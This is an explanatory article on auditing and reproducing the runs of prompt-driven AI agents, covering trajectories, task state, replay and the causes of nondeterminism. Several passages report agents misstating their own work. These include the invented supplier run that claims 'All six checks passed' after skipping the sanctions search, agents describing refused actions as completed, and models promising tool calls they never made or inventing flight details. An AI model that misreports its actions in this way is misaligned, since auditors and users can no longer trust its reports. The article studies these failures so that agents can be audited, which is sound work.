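# Auditing and reproducing the runs of prompt-driven AI agents

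## What an agent run is, and what it means to audit or reproduce one

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives text, chooses an action such as a database query, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Agents write software and answer customers, and organisations have started to give them office work that used to follow a written procedure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a bank that lets an agent approve loans. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) reports that the prevailing way to build such an agent is to put the whole procedure into the prompt and let the model carry it out.

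Eventually someone will want to know what an agent did in a particular case, or to get the same result again. This is fairly routine with conventional software, because the same input produces the same output. An agent may produce different outputs from the same input. People also use "audit" and "reproduce" for several different operations on an agent's runs.

### The loop and its record

A language model only turns one text into another. A program around it, the scaffold (or harness), assembles the input, runs the tools and decides when to stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's computer. The scaffold first combines the instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. The model receives this input as a sequence of tokens, which are numbers that stand for short pieces of text,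 and generates new tokens. The new tokens form either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. If the model makes a tool call, the scaffold executes it, appends the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message without a tool call.

In this design the server keeps no conversation between requests, so the scaffold sends the full text every time. Anyone checking a run can therefore find in request 20 everything the model had to go on at step 20, apart from what it learned in training. Each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged, which Bolin explains is meant to save computation, because the server can reuse its earlier work on an identical opening.

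The text that the model receives at one step is its context. The full ordered sequence of inputs, model outputs and tool results is the trajectory, and a transcript is the trajectory in readable form. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, define the trajectory of run number *j* as the first context followed by every step of the run in order:

$$\tau_j = C_1 \oplus S_1 \oplus S_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus S_K, \qquad \text{where } S_k = G_k \oplus R_k$$

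Here $C_1$ is the first context, with the instructions and the user's request. $S_k$ is step *k*, which has two parts. $G_k$ is whatever the model generates at step *k*, including any reasoning, ordinary text and tool calls. $R_k$ is the environment's response, usually a tool result. $K$ is the number of steps, and the sign $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text end to end. The context at any later step is then simply the trajectory up to that point:

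$$C_k = C_1 \oplus S_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus S_{k-1}$$

Someone with the complete trajectory can work out what the model saw at every step only if the scaffold appends to the context and never deletes from it. Bjarnason and colleagues restrict their definition to such scaffolds. Many agents on long tasks use compaction, which replaces the conversation with something shorter when it approaches the model's context limit. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has the model summarise its own history and continues from the summary plus the five files it accessed last. In Codex, the replacement includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read. After compaction, the context no longer matches the trajectory up to that step, so a reader who has only the original messages will misjudge what the model had to work with.

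### An invented example: six checks on a supplier

Suppose a purchasing department uses an agent to vet new suppliers. This example, including both runs below, is invented. The agent has one tool for each check, and its prompt, in outline, is as follows.

> Vet the supplier that the user names. Carry out all six checks, then approve or refuse.
>
> 1. Register: confirm that the company is active in the company register.
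> 2. Owners: obtain the names of its owners.
> 3. Sanctions: search the sanctions list for the company and for every owner from check 2.
> 4. Bank: confirm that the account is in the company's name.
> 5. Insurance: confirm that liability cover has at least six months to run.
> 6. Credit: obtain the credit score, which must be 60 or more.
>
> Approve only if all six checks pass. Finish with the decision and a one-sentence reason.

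The user asks about a firm named Halden Fittings, on two occasions, with the same prompt.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Register: active | Register: active |
| 2 | Owners: Varga and Lind | Owners: Varga and Lind |
| 3 | Sanctions, three names: no match | Bank: account in company's name |
| 4 | Bank: account in company's name | Insurance: 14 months left |
| 5 | Insurance: 14 months left | Credit: 71 |
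| 6 | Credit: 71 | "Approve. All six checks passed." |
| 7 | "Approve. All six checks passed." | |

In run A, $K$ is 7, and $R_7$ is empty because no tool call follows the decision. Run B is one step shorter, and its agent never checked the sanctions list. Its decision happens to be right, since run A found no match on the list. A manager who reads only the last line of each run cannot tell them apart.

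Schabert and Peters measured how often real agents do something like this. They gave four open-weight models procedures from SOP-Bench, a benchmark of industrial operating procedures, with the full procedure in the prompt. In the business verification domain, each model reached 31% to 49% of its correct answers without calling any of the prescribed verification tools. These answers are called ungrounded because the model reached them without carrying out the prescribed steps. Across twelve domains, ungrounded correct answers made up 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials.

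That lower figure would not include run B, however. Schabert and Peters count a run as following the procedure if it called at least half of the expected tools, and run B called five out of six. Under a stricter count that requires every expected tool, two of the more capable models, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, passed in 87% and 89% of their runs, so about one run in eight or nine left out at least one expected call. Some of these may not be breaches, because for some branching procedures the expected set is estimated from what most correct runs did.

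### What is static, and where the task state is

Such an agent's prompt is static because someone fixes the instructions before the run and nobody revises them as the task proceeds. The context still grows at every step, because the scaffold adds everything else after the instructions. Even when the user changes the agent's permissions or working directory mid-session, Codex's scaffold appends a message about the change and leaves the earlier text alone. In the supplier example, the list of six checks has the same wording at step 6 as at step 1, with none ticked off.

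The items ticked off would be the task state, the facts that determine what may happen next. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) defines it as $G = (V, E, \sigma, \alpha)$. $V$ is the set of steps, and $E$ is the set of prerequisite relations between them. The function $\sigma$ gives each step a status (to do, blocked, done or cancelled), and $\alpha$ is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly authorised the agent to repeat. For Halden Fittings, $V$ has seven members, the six checks and the decision. The sanctions search requires the owners' names, and the decision requires all six checks. At step 6 of run B, the sanctions search is still "to do", so the decision is blocked, but the agent makes it anyway. Zhang and colleagues class this error as premature execution. They mark a step "done" only when there is evidence that it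 ran, so the agent's closing claim that all six checks passed does not change the state.

A purely prompt-driven agent has no such record outside the conversation. In *SKILL.state*, Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026) propose an agent that receives the fixed procedure $P$, a structured state $\Sigma_t$ and the latest observation $O_t$ at each step. They contrast it with the conventional agent, which has $P$ and a growing history from which the model must reconstruct the state at every step. *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026) treats this reconstruction as a separate source of variance that remains even when model and tool behaviour are constant.

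A complete history can be less useful to an agent than a state, even though the state follows from it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) tested how well one agent continues work that another has begun. GPT-5.4 met all criteria in 57.9% of cases when it had the full history, and in 85.3% when it was also given the target state. Part of that gap probably has little to do with keeping track of state, because the supplied state contained the expected targets, which no real agent would have. Still, the agent failed in over two-fifths of cases when it had only the history, although nothing was missing from it.

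Task state is easy to confuse with the model's reasoning, some of which is never written down. Suppose that before step 3 of run A, the model writes that it has found two owners and will therefore search for three names. That sentence is written reasoning. It is part of $G_3$, and anyone can read it. In run B, the model writes nothing between finding the owners and checking the bank account that explains the missing search. It may have treated the register entry as sufficient, or lost its place in the list. Whatever inference led to the bank check is implicit reasoning, which does not appear in the trajectory. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary logs can show where and when an agent failed but give little insight into why.

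*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes two agents that investigate a database fault. Both check the listener, the process that accepts connections. One does so because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer, the other because it noticed the letters "TNS" in the error message. Their tool calls and recorded state at that step are identical, even though their reasons differ. Codex is an intermediate case because it stores the reasoning the model generated, but as a readable summary and an encrypted version, so an auditor sees only the summary.

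### Auditing a run

Auditing a run means checking from evidence what the agent did, what information it acted on, and whether it followed the rules that applied. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditing from auditability, which a system has if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to be audited. The goal of both is accountability, meaning that someone can determine compliance and assign responsibility. The paper gives the auditor five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who or what was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy.

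The compliance question has three possible answers: yes, no, and undecidable from the record. Suppose one rule requires a sanctions search before approval. A complete log of tool names is enough to decide whether a run followed this rule, and run B did not. If the log may be incomplete, a missing entry can mean that the search never ran or that the recorder missed it, and Nian and colleagues leave open the general problem of telling these apart. Suppose another rule requires the search to include every owner. If the log has tool names without their arguments, nobody can decide whether even run A complied, although the agent did everything right. Nian and colleagues prove, as a small proposition, that when the record omits a field that a rule depends on, the rule is undecidable however many events the log contains.

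An audit in this sense can do without the implicit reasoning. It examines individual actions that matter to policy, such as a query, a payment or an approval, so the auditor can find run B in breach without knowing why the model skipped the search. Someone who wants to prevent another such breach will need to know more.

### Three senses of reproducing a run

Papers on agent runs use "replay" inconsistently. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) uses it for running an agent again. Two papers titled *NovaFabric* (2026), about a recorder for agent runs, differ on what "exact" replay means. In the September paper, it means re-executing a run on the same model weights, data and environment, while in the October paper, it is a read-only report on whether a run qualifies.

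Replay means stepping through a run again with the recorded model and tool outputs, without generating new ones. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) sets out the principle, which comes from debuggers for ordinary programs. The recorder stores every input that could vary, most importantly the model's output, and the rest of the program, which is deterministic, can then run again with the stored values. A replay of run B can show what information the agent had when it approved Halden Fittings, but not whether it would approve the firm again, because replay does not call the model.

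Re-execution means running the agent again from the same inputs and letting it generate new outputs. It can show whether the agent, as it stands today, still completes the procedure, but not why run B left out the sanctions search. The new run may well include the search, but that would not excuse the earlier omission. A vendor can change a hosted model between runs, so the October NovaFabric paper treats a rerun next month as a new experiment. According to the September paper, the outputs may diverge even with the same weights, data and environment, unless the original run was deterministic.

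Anyone rerunning an agent also has to decide how to handle its tools. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries the real tools and any difference may come from changed data, from one with frozen tool responses, which isolates the agent's own behaviour. Frozen responses don't cover calls that the original run never made. In the supplier example, run B didn't search the sanctions list, so if the agent searches it when rerun, the log has no response to return, and the experimenter needs a rule for such calls.

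Statistical replication means obtaining the same distribution of outcomes over many runs, even though single runs differ. It suits agents because their correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued", as Huo and colleagues put it. An auditor can use it to find out how often the agent skips the sanctions search, but has to check the log to find out whether the agent skipped it in the run that approved Halden Fittings.

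Two common measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* succeed. Suppose that 8 out of 10 supplier runs complete all six checks. Of the 120 ways to pick three runs from the ten, 56 contain only complete runs, so pass^3 is about 47%. Only two runs are incomplete, so any three include a complete one and pass@3 is 100%. Bjarnason and colleagues found similar gaps when they ran each of their agents ten times on 500 software tasks. One agent succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Pass^k is the better measure for a compliance procedure, because a supplier normally goes through vetting once and nobody picks the best of five runs.

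Whether two runs count as the same depends on what has to match. Khatchadourian compared repeated runs on synthetic financial tasks at several levels. Claude Sonnet 4 ran three times on each of 50 cases of faulty data. All three runs recorded the same decision in 84% of cases, used the same set of tools in 56%, and produced the same sequence of tool names in only 26%. In one case, all three runs decided to quarantine a record with a negative price, but only the first also called the tool that escalates to a human. The 84% may overstate agreement somewhat, because the test program filled in "quarantine" whenever it could not find a valid decision in the output, and the logs do not show how often it did. By these measures, runs A and B agree on the decision but differ in both the set of tools and their order.

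## How a procedure written only in the prompt gets lost over many steps

Run B left out the sanctions search even though the instruction to make it was in the context at every step. The model still had to work out each time which part of the procedure applied next. When the procedure exists only as text, the model has to get five things right around every tool call, and it can fail at any of them without causing an error message.

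Before step 5 of run A, the context holds the list of six checks, four tool calls and their results, but nothing marks check 5 as next. The model must work out its place by comparing the list with the calls. When run B jumped to the bank account check, no error occurred, because that check does not need the result of a sanctions search.

The model also has to decide which steps have the inputs they need. If an agent runs the sanctions search before it has the owners' names, it can only look up the company. The tool will return "no match", which is correct for the company, but neither owner will have been checked. The model can also choose the right tool and give it the wrong parameters. If it types "Vargas" for "Varga", the tool again returns "no match", and the log shows a successful search.

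The model also has to interpret the results correctly. Suppose today is 7 October and the insurance tool returns an expiry date of 20 February. The cover has less than five months left, so the check should fail, but a model that miscounts the months will pass it. Finally, the model has to use its earlier findings when it reaches a conclusion. Suppose it finds that the bank account is in a director's name and writes that it will return to this after the other checks. Two steps later, it may still finish with "All six checks passed."

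Software returns an error message only when it cannot carry out the model's call. In all of these cases it could, so it returned no error, and nothing in the scaffold compares the calls with the list of checks.

Some of this work gets harder as the run goes on, because the model has to find its place in a growing history. But even if step 50 were no harder than step 5, more steps would mean more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.98$, the probability of completing all steps is 87% for the seven-step run A and 36% for a fifty-step procedure. Real agents sometimes recover, and their errors are probably not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide.

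### More steps, fewer successes

*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) directly varied the number of steps in three text games where a program can compute the best moves at any point. In ListWorld, the agent shortens a list by removing one element at a time, from left to right. Each removal shifts the positions of all later elements, so the agent has to keep working out the list's current state. In TreeWorld, it searches a branching tree for a particular value and sees only the branches it has opened. In GridWorld, it crosses a grid with holes in it.

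Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two of the models tested, did well on short tasks, but their success rates dropped steeply as the tasks got longer. Even where the agent almost never finished, more than 60% of its moves were among the best available. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since at 60% per step a ten-step task would succeed about 0.6% of the time. Mistakes are especially damaging in ListWorld because the agent cannot put an element back.

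Rakhsha and colleagues then tested which skill the agent lacked by supplying each one perfectly. For planning, they described a small subtask before each move, and completing it was an optimal move. For state tracking, they gave the exact current state, such as the agent's position on the grid. They also pruned the history by deleting the earlier steps and restating the task as if it began from the current state. Because pruning relies on the current state, it only works with state tracking, which leaves six combinations to test, including no help at all.

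Planning improved results most consistently, but other interventions helped more in some games. In ListWorld, pruning the history helped most, and planning did very little for the Gemma 3 models that Rakhsha and colleagues also tested there. In TreeWorld, state tracking helped most, probably because the agent has to backtrack. In GridWorld, planning helped, state tracking had little effect, and pruning made results worse.

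The results also depended on model size. The researchers gave larger models longer tasks so that all the models started from similar success rates and could be compared fairly. Pruning helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters but harmed those with 14 and 32 billion. Larger models tended to gain more from state tracking.

A written procedure like the supplier prompt already contains most of the plan but not the state, so the state-tracking result is probably the most relevant one for agents of this kind. Still, the games test whether an agent can find a good path more than whether it follows a prescribed one. The models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, because token limits had made them perform worse with it on in preliminary runs.

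*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2025, reports an earlier and much larger experiment that varied the number of turns in a conversation. The experiment used six kinds of task, such as writing a Python function or a database query. A simulated user revealed each instruction in pieces, at most one per turn. Over more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, average performance fell by 39% compared with giving the whole instruction at once. The wording of the pieces explains little of the drop, because the models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in a single message.

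Most of the loss came from inconsistency. A model's best runs got only about 16% worse, while the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models tended to guess details the user had not yet given, propose a complete answer too early, and then build on that answer.

For 31 of the instructions, Laban and colleagues also varied the number of pieces from one to eight, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became unreliable with only two pieces, and the paper concludes that splitting the instructions further makes no major difference. But GPT-4o seems to have become less reliable with further splitting, since the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile of its scores was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped growing after three pieces.

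These results are now mostly of historical interest, since the newest models in the study, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. The supplier agent's situation is also different, because it has the whole procedure from the start and only the tool results arrive piece by piece. It might well make a similar early guess and stick to it, but this experiment does not test that.

### Showing the agent its state

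If the agent lacks the task state, showing it the state should help, and Zhang and colleagues tested whether that is enough. Schabert and Peters also tried giving the model one step at a time, but Zhang and colleagues left the whole plan in the prompt. They kept the task rules, the model and the simulated projects the same, and varied only how strongly they presented the state to the agent.

Each project is a procurement plan of 5, 10, 15 or 18 steps, which a simulated user works through in 44 turns. The user asks for steps out of order and cancels one midway. As traps, the user twice asks for a step whose prerequisites are unfinished, twice requests a finished step again without ordering a redo, and once asks about the cancelled step. The user also orders one genuine redo. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with the step's code and a new work-order number, which a program can check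 exactly. An episode counts as a success only if the agent handles every turn correctly.

The agent worked under four conditions:

- **Raw transcript:** it had only the plan and the conversation so far.
- **Checklist:** the exact status of every step also appeared with each user message.
- **Directive:** a program worked out which step the user meant and added one instruction, for example that the step was already done and the agent should not redo it.
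- **Enforcement:** the agent received the same instruction, and the program also refused any action that the state did not allow.

The table gives the share of successful episodes, first for 10-step projects and then for 15-step projects with more prerequisites. Each figure comes from 128 episodes.

| Condition | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning at each turn |
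|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 25% / 32% | 38% / 50% | 80% / 63% |
| Checklist | 32% / 36% | 55% / 59% | 80% / 88% |
| Directive | 68% / 75% | 84% / 87% | 88% / 95% |
| Enforcement | 98% / 97% | 98% / 98% | 95% / 93% |

Without reasoning, an accurate checklist helped surprisingly little. For the smaller model, the improvement over the raw transcript was not statistically significant.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues reran the turns where the user requests a finished step again, changing one thing at a time. With the raw transcript, Qwen3-235B repeated the step in 21% of samples. In 42 of the 52 repeats they examined closely, the reply never mentioned that the step was done. The model checked the prerequisites, found them satisfied and went ahead without checking whether the step still needed doing.

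Adding the checklist to the user's message cut the rate to 10%, but adding it to the system prompt, which holds the fixed instructions, had no effect. When the researchers deleted the agent's own earlier record of completing the step, the rate rose to 79%. The model evidently relied more on its own past output than on the status it was shown. Consistent with this, agents that kept their own unverified ledger succeeded in 70% of the 10-step projects and 79% of the denser 15-step projects, well above agents given the accurate checklist.

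Qwen3.6-35B repeated a finished step 103 times. In 58 of those cases, it first stated that the step was already done, then wrote the line that carries it out anyway. When the same model used real tool calls instead of written lines, it repeated finished steps in only 2% of cases, so part of its poor results in the table comes from the text format.

The scores near 98% under enforcement mostly reflect the quality of the program. Zhang and colleagues calculated that an agent that blindly attempted every request would score 100% if the program had the correct state. The program also has to match each request to the right step. When another model reworded the requests in a 64-episode test, success fell from 100% to 78% with enforcement and from 92% to 58% with directives, but did not change significantly in the other two conditions. The program had matched some requests to the wrong step, and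 the agent followed it and skipped work that was still due.

When a program enforces the procedure by refusing actions, the transcript can also be misleading. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused actions looked completed in the agent's reply. This stopped when the program notified the agent of a refusal in the same turn.

The benefit of enforcement depended on the task as well. On an airline customer-service benchmark, enforcement raised Qwen3-235B's success from 39% to 54% but made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which already rarely broke the airline's rules. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from ordinary text that something is due, enforcing the program's judgement lowered Qwen3.6-35B's score from 63% to 55%.

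Reasoning before each turn fixed many of the failures. Across all the project types, Qwen3-235B with reasoning succeeded in 63% to 82% of episodes from the raw transcript, still below both the directive and the enforcement conditions. The frontier model DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 32 of its episodes from the raw transcript, but only when it used reasoning and the plan stated that each step is performed once. With reasoning but without that sentence, it completed 16. With the sentence but without reasoning, it completed 11.

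This experiment gives little direct evidence about depth because every episode had 44 turns, even though the plans varied in size. Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B's success from the raw transcript stayed between 34% and 50% across plan sizes, and it was higher for the dense 15-step projects than for the 10-step ones. Agents clearly lose track of state within a conversation of this length, but any claim that they would do so more often in a longer one is an inference.

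### Successes that broke the rules

Zhang and colleagues could catch every wrong action because their program knew the correct one at each turn. Many benchmarks check little beyond the outcome, like the manager who reads only the last line of each supplier run. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, proposed procedure-aware evaluation to find successful runs that broke the rules on the way. It describes a procedure with five parts:

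$$\mathcal{F} = (\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{T}, \Omega)$$

$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of possible states of the environment, which includes the databases and facts about the session, such as whether the user has logged in. $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, which read information, write changes or communicate with the user. $\mathcal{O}$ covers what the agent can observe: the policy and tool descriptions, the system's responses and the dialogue. $\mathcal{T}$ determines how a write changes the environment, and $\Omega$ determines what a read returns.

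An ordinary log of tool calls shows whether the agent used the right tools. Recording policy, data, statements and actions separately also lets an auditor check them against each other. There are four such checks, and run B fails at least two.

| Check | What it compares | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Actions with the policy | Fails: approval without a sanctions search |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the policy with the policy itself | Passes |
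| Execution consistency | Claimed actions with actual ones | Fails: six checks claimed, five made |
| Data faithfulness | Reported data with tool results | Arguable: the claim implies a sanctions result that no tool returned |

Each check gives a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. Cao and colleagues multiply these scores by the benchmark's own verdict $U$, which is 1 for a success:

$$U' = U \cdot I_{pc} \cdot I_{pf} \cdot I_{ec} \cdot I_{df} \cdot I_{intent} \cdot I_{qf}$$

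The first four $I$ terms are the checks in the table, in order. The last two record whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. If any term is zero, the product is zero. If a benchmark accepted run B's correct decision, $U$ would be 1 and $U'$ would be 0, which Cao and colleagues call a corrupt success.

The method was applied to τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with four attempts at each task. The last column below is derived from the other two.

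| Model and domain | Successes by the benchmark's count | Successes without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

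The gap matters even more when an agent has to succeed on every run. GPT-5 had the best pass^4 in retail at 58%, but this fell to 24% when all four runs also had to be free of violations. The stricter count also changed the ranking in retail, placing Mistral-Large-3 below Kimi-K2-Thinking, which it had beaten on the ordinary count.

The models broke the rules in different ways. In the airline domain, GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action the policy did not allow. It also sometimes promised an action after the user had confirmed, but never made the tool call. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly misstated or broke the policy, while Mistral-Large-3 often got refund sums wrong or made up flight details.

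These rates are far higher than the few per cent of ungrounded correct answers that Schabert and Peters found, but Schabert and Peters give a share of all trials, while Cao and colleagues give a share of successes. Cao and colleagues also include any misstatement to the user, and their score counts a slightly wrong remark about the policy the same as a forbidden refund.

GPT-5 was the judge for most of these checks, including those on its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had marked as corrupt and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. There were therefore few false alarms, but because they reviewed only marked cases, they could not tell how many violations GPT-5 had missed. They also did not vary the length of the tasks, which averaged between 23 and 28 turns. Their results show that rule-breaking is common in runs of that length, but not whether it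 increases with more steps.

### Whether stronger models solve the problem

Most of this evidence suggests that stronger models have less of this problem. Larger models did better in all three of Rakhsha and colleagues' game environments. GPT-5 had the smallest share of corrupt successes in both domains. Qwen3.6-35B followed the program's directives 85% of the time on the trap turns of the denser 15-step projects, compared with 95% for Qwen3-235B and 100% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

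Laban and colleagues, however, found that stronger models lost about as much of their performance as weaker ones, and that the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. This may be because the user had not yet given the models all the information they needed. Reasoning can't recover missing information, and the reasoning models' longer replies may have contained more guesses. In the procurement projects, by contrast, everything the agent needed was already in the transcript, so a model that reasoned carefully could reconstruct the state. The supplier agent's situation is closer to that of the procurement projects.

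That makes DeepSeek V4 Pro's perfect score the most encouraging result here for prompt-driven agents, but it rests on only 32 episodes. A model that fails one episode in twenty would still pass all 32 about one time in five.

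## Why the same prompt produces different runs

In the supplier example, runs A and B had identical contexts up to step 3, where run A searched the sanctions list and run B went on to the bank account. The difference therefore arose when the model generated its output. In real systems, the provider and the tools can also introduce differences. Lowering the temperature, the usual remedy, affects only one of these causes.

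### Random sampling

A language model assigns a number, the logit, to every token that could come next. Software on the server turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature $T$ determines how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. If token *i* has logit $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose only two tokens are plausible at step 3. One begins a sanctions search and has a logit of 5, and the other begins a bank check and has a logit of 3. The bank check has a probability of 12% at temperature 1 and about 0.1% at temperature 0.3. The formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so the software takes the token with the largest logit instead, and the agent should always search the sanctions list.

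A forgotten setting can therefore matter a great deal. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 runs, was meant to use a temperature of 0.3, but the program never sent this setting to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. With GPT-5, the user cannot set the temperature at all, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025).

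Sampling alone would not make a run unrepeatable, because the draws come from a pseudo-random number generator that produces the same numbers from the same seed. At temperature 0 there is no draw, yet outputs still vary. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for llama3.1-8b. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Temperature has a large effect, but something else must be changing the logits.

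### Arithmetic on a shared server

Computers round the result of an addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. The 16-bit number format bfloat16, which is common in AI, can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 after rounding, and so does adding a second 1. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 plus 2 is 258. A model's logits depend on a huge number of sums. Servers do many of them at higher precision, but small rounding differences remain.

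The order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together as a batch. Its kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, may split up a sum differently for a batch of ten requests than for a batch of eleven. The same request can therefore produce slightly different logits when the batch size changes.

At temperature 0, a tiny rounding difference doesn't change which token the model picks if the top two logits are 5 and 3, but it could reverse their order if they are 5.000 and 4.999. The agent would then check the bank account first, and the model would continue from a different text.

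*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports a small test in which the experimenters sent identical requests with the same seed to a model hosted by a third party, at temperature 1.0. None of the four completions they could compare came out the same. A server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls bit for bit. The hosted service's responses lacked the field that identifies a server's configuration, so it may have ignored the seed.

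### What deterministic inference costs

In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Within a year, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, offered deterministic modes.

Those modes may not be enough. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state always produce logits that are identical to the last bit. Changes in batch size can break this, and so can processing a long prompt in chunks of varying size or reusing stored work from an earlier request with the same opening, which Codex's requests encourage. In tests that varied these conditions, both vLLM's and SGLang's modes produced mismatched logits. *Vosti* presents a system that its developers designed and verified to avoid such mismatches.

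Estimates of the cost differ widely:

- *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server with eleven simultaneous requests. When one of them required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and total throughput fell by 56%.
- *CoRun* (2026) keeps the faster kernels but controls the size and shape of each batch, partly by padding. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant inference. It works best when all requests need to be deterministic.
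- *EigenAI* (2026) reports about 1.8% more latency for its own system, with identical outputs even while other jobs competed for the processor.

These figures come from the developers of competing systems and use different baselines, so they do not give a single estimate of the overhead. Still, they suggest that an organisation with its own servers can run deterministic inference with tolerable overhead. Customers of a hosted model depend on what the provider offers.

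Even a fully deterministic agent is guaranteed to repeat a run only when the input is exactly the same. In the drift study, altering the prompts at temperature 0 raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for gpt-4o-mini and from 9% to 27% for llama3.1-8b. A deterministic agent could vet Halden Fittings the same way a hundred times, then skip a check when a user rewords the request.

### Changes at the provider and in the tools

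A provider can also change the model, and customers may find this hard to detect. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) tested relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models, and tested them again 11 to 18 days later. Some results changed, but according to the paper, this alone does not establish that a relay had switched models. The experimenters had not tested the official services against themselves in the same way, so they did not know how often results would change without a switch. Anyone who suspects an unannounced update likewise needs a record of how much the agent's runs ordinarily varied before the suspected change.

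Heavy traffic can end a run. In the study of AI attackers, 91 of 1,135 calls to Anthropic returned an overload error. The program did not retry after this error, so 39 of Claude's 100 runs ended early. Most of the measured variation between Claude's runs therefore came from Anthropic's capacity during those seven hours.

An agent's tools can behave differently even when its actions are the same. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web applications where the agent acts by writing code. They did not call a model. The printed output, database changes and verdict all matched the original in only 42 runs. When they reset the random number generator before each step, 68 matched.

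Most of the mismatches were minor. In 25 of the 29, the first difference was in the text about when a login token expires, and at least 24 of those runs ended with the same database changes and verdict as the original. The other four had matching output but left different data in the database. The text differences did no harm here because the code stayed the same, but Liu and Lu note that a live agent could react to them.

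Sometimes the environment changes whether a run passes. In *PreAct* (2026), a fixed sequence of actions in Chrome passed the checker on three of five repeats because the browser's session state and history differed after each reset. Replaying recorded outputs avoids this problem.

### An experiment with 60,000 trajectories

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest study of how much these causes matter over whole runs. They tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in open-source software, where automated tests check the agent's repair. The models were Qwen3-32B, a version of it fine-tuned for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and the larger coding model Devstral-2.

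The researchers ran each model in two scaffolds. They wrote the first, nano-agent, so that no model could have been trained in it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and DeepSWE-preview was trained in it. They ran each pair of model and scaffold on 500 tasks, ten times at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at temperature 0. This gave 12 configurations of model, scaffold and temperature, and 60,000 trajectories in total.

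The table gives the mean share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between the ten runs in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
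| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

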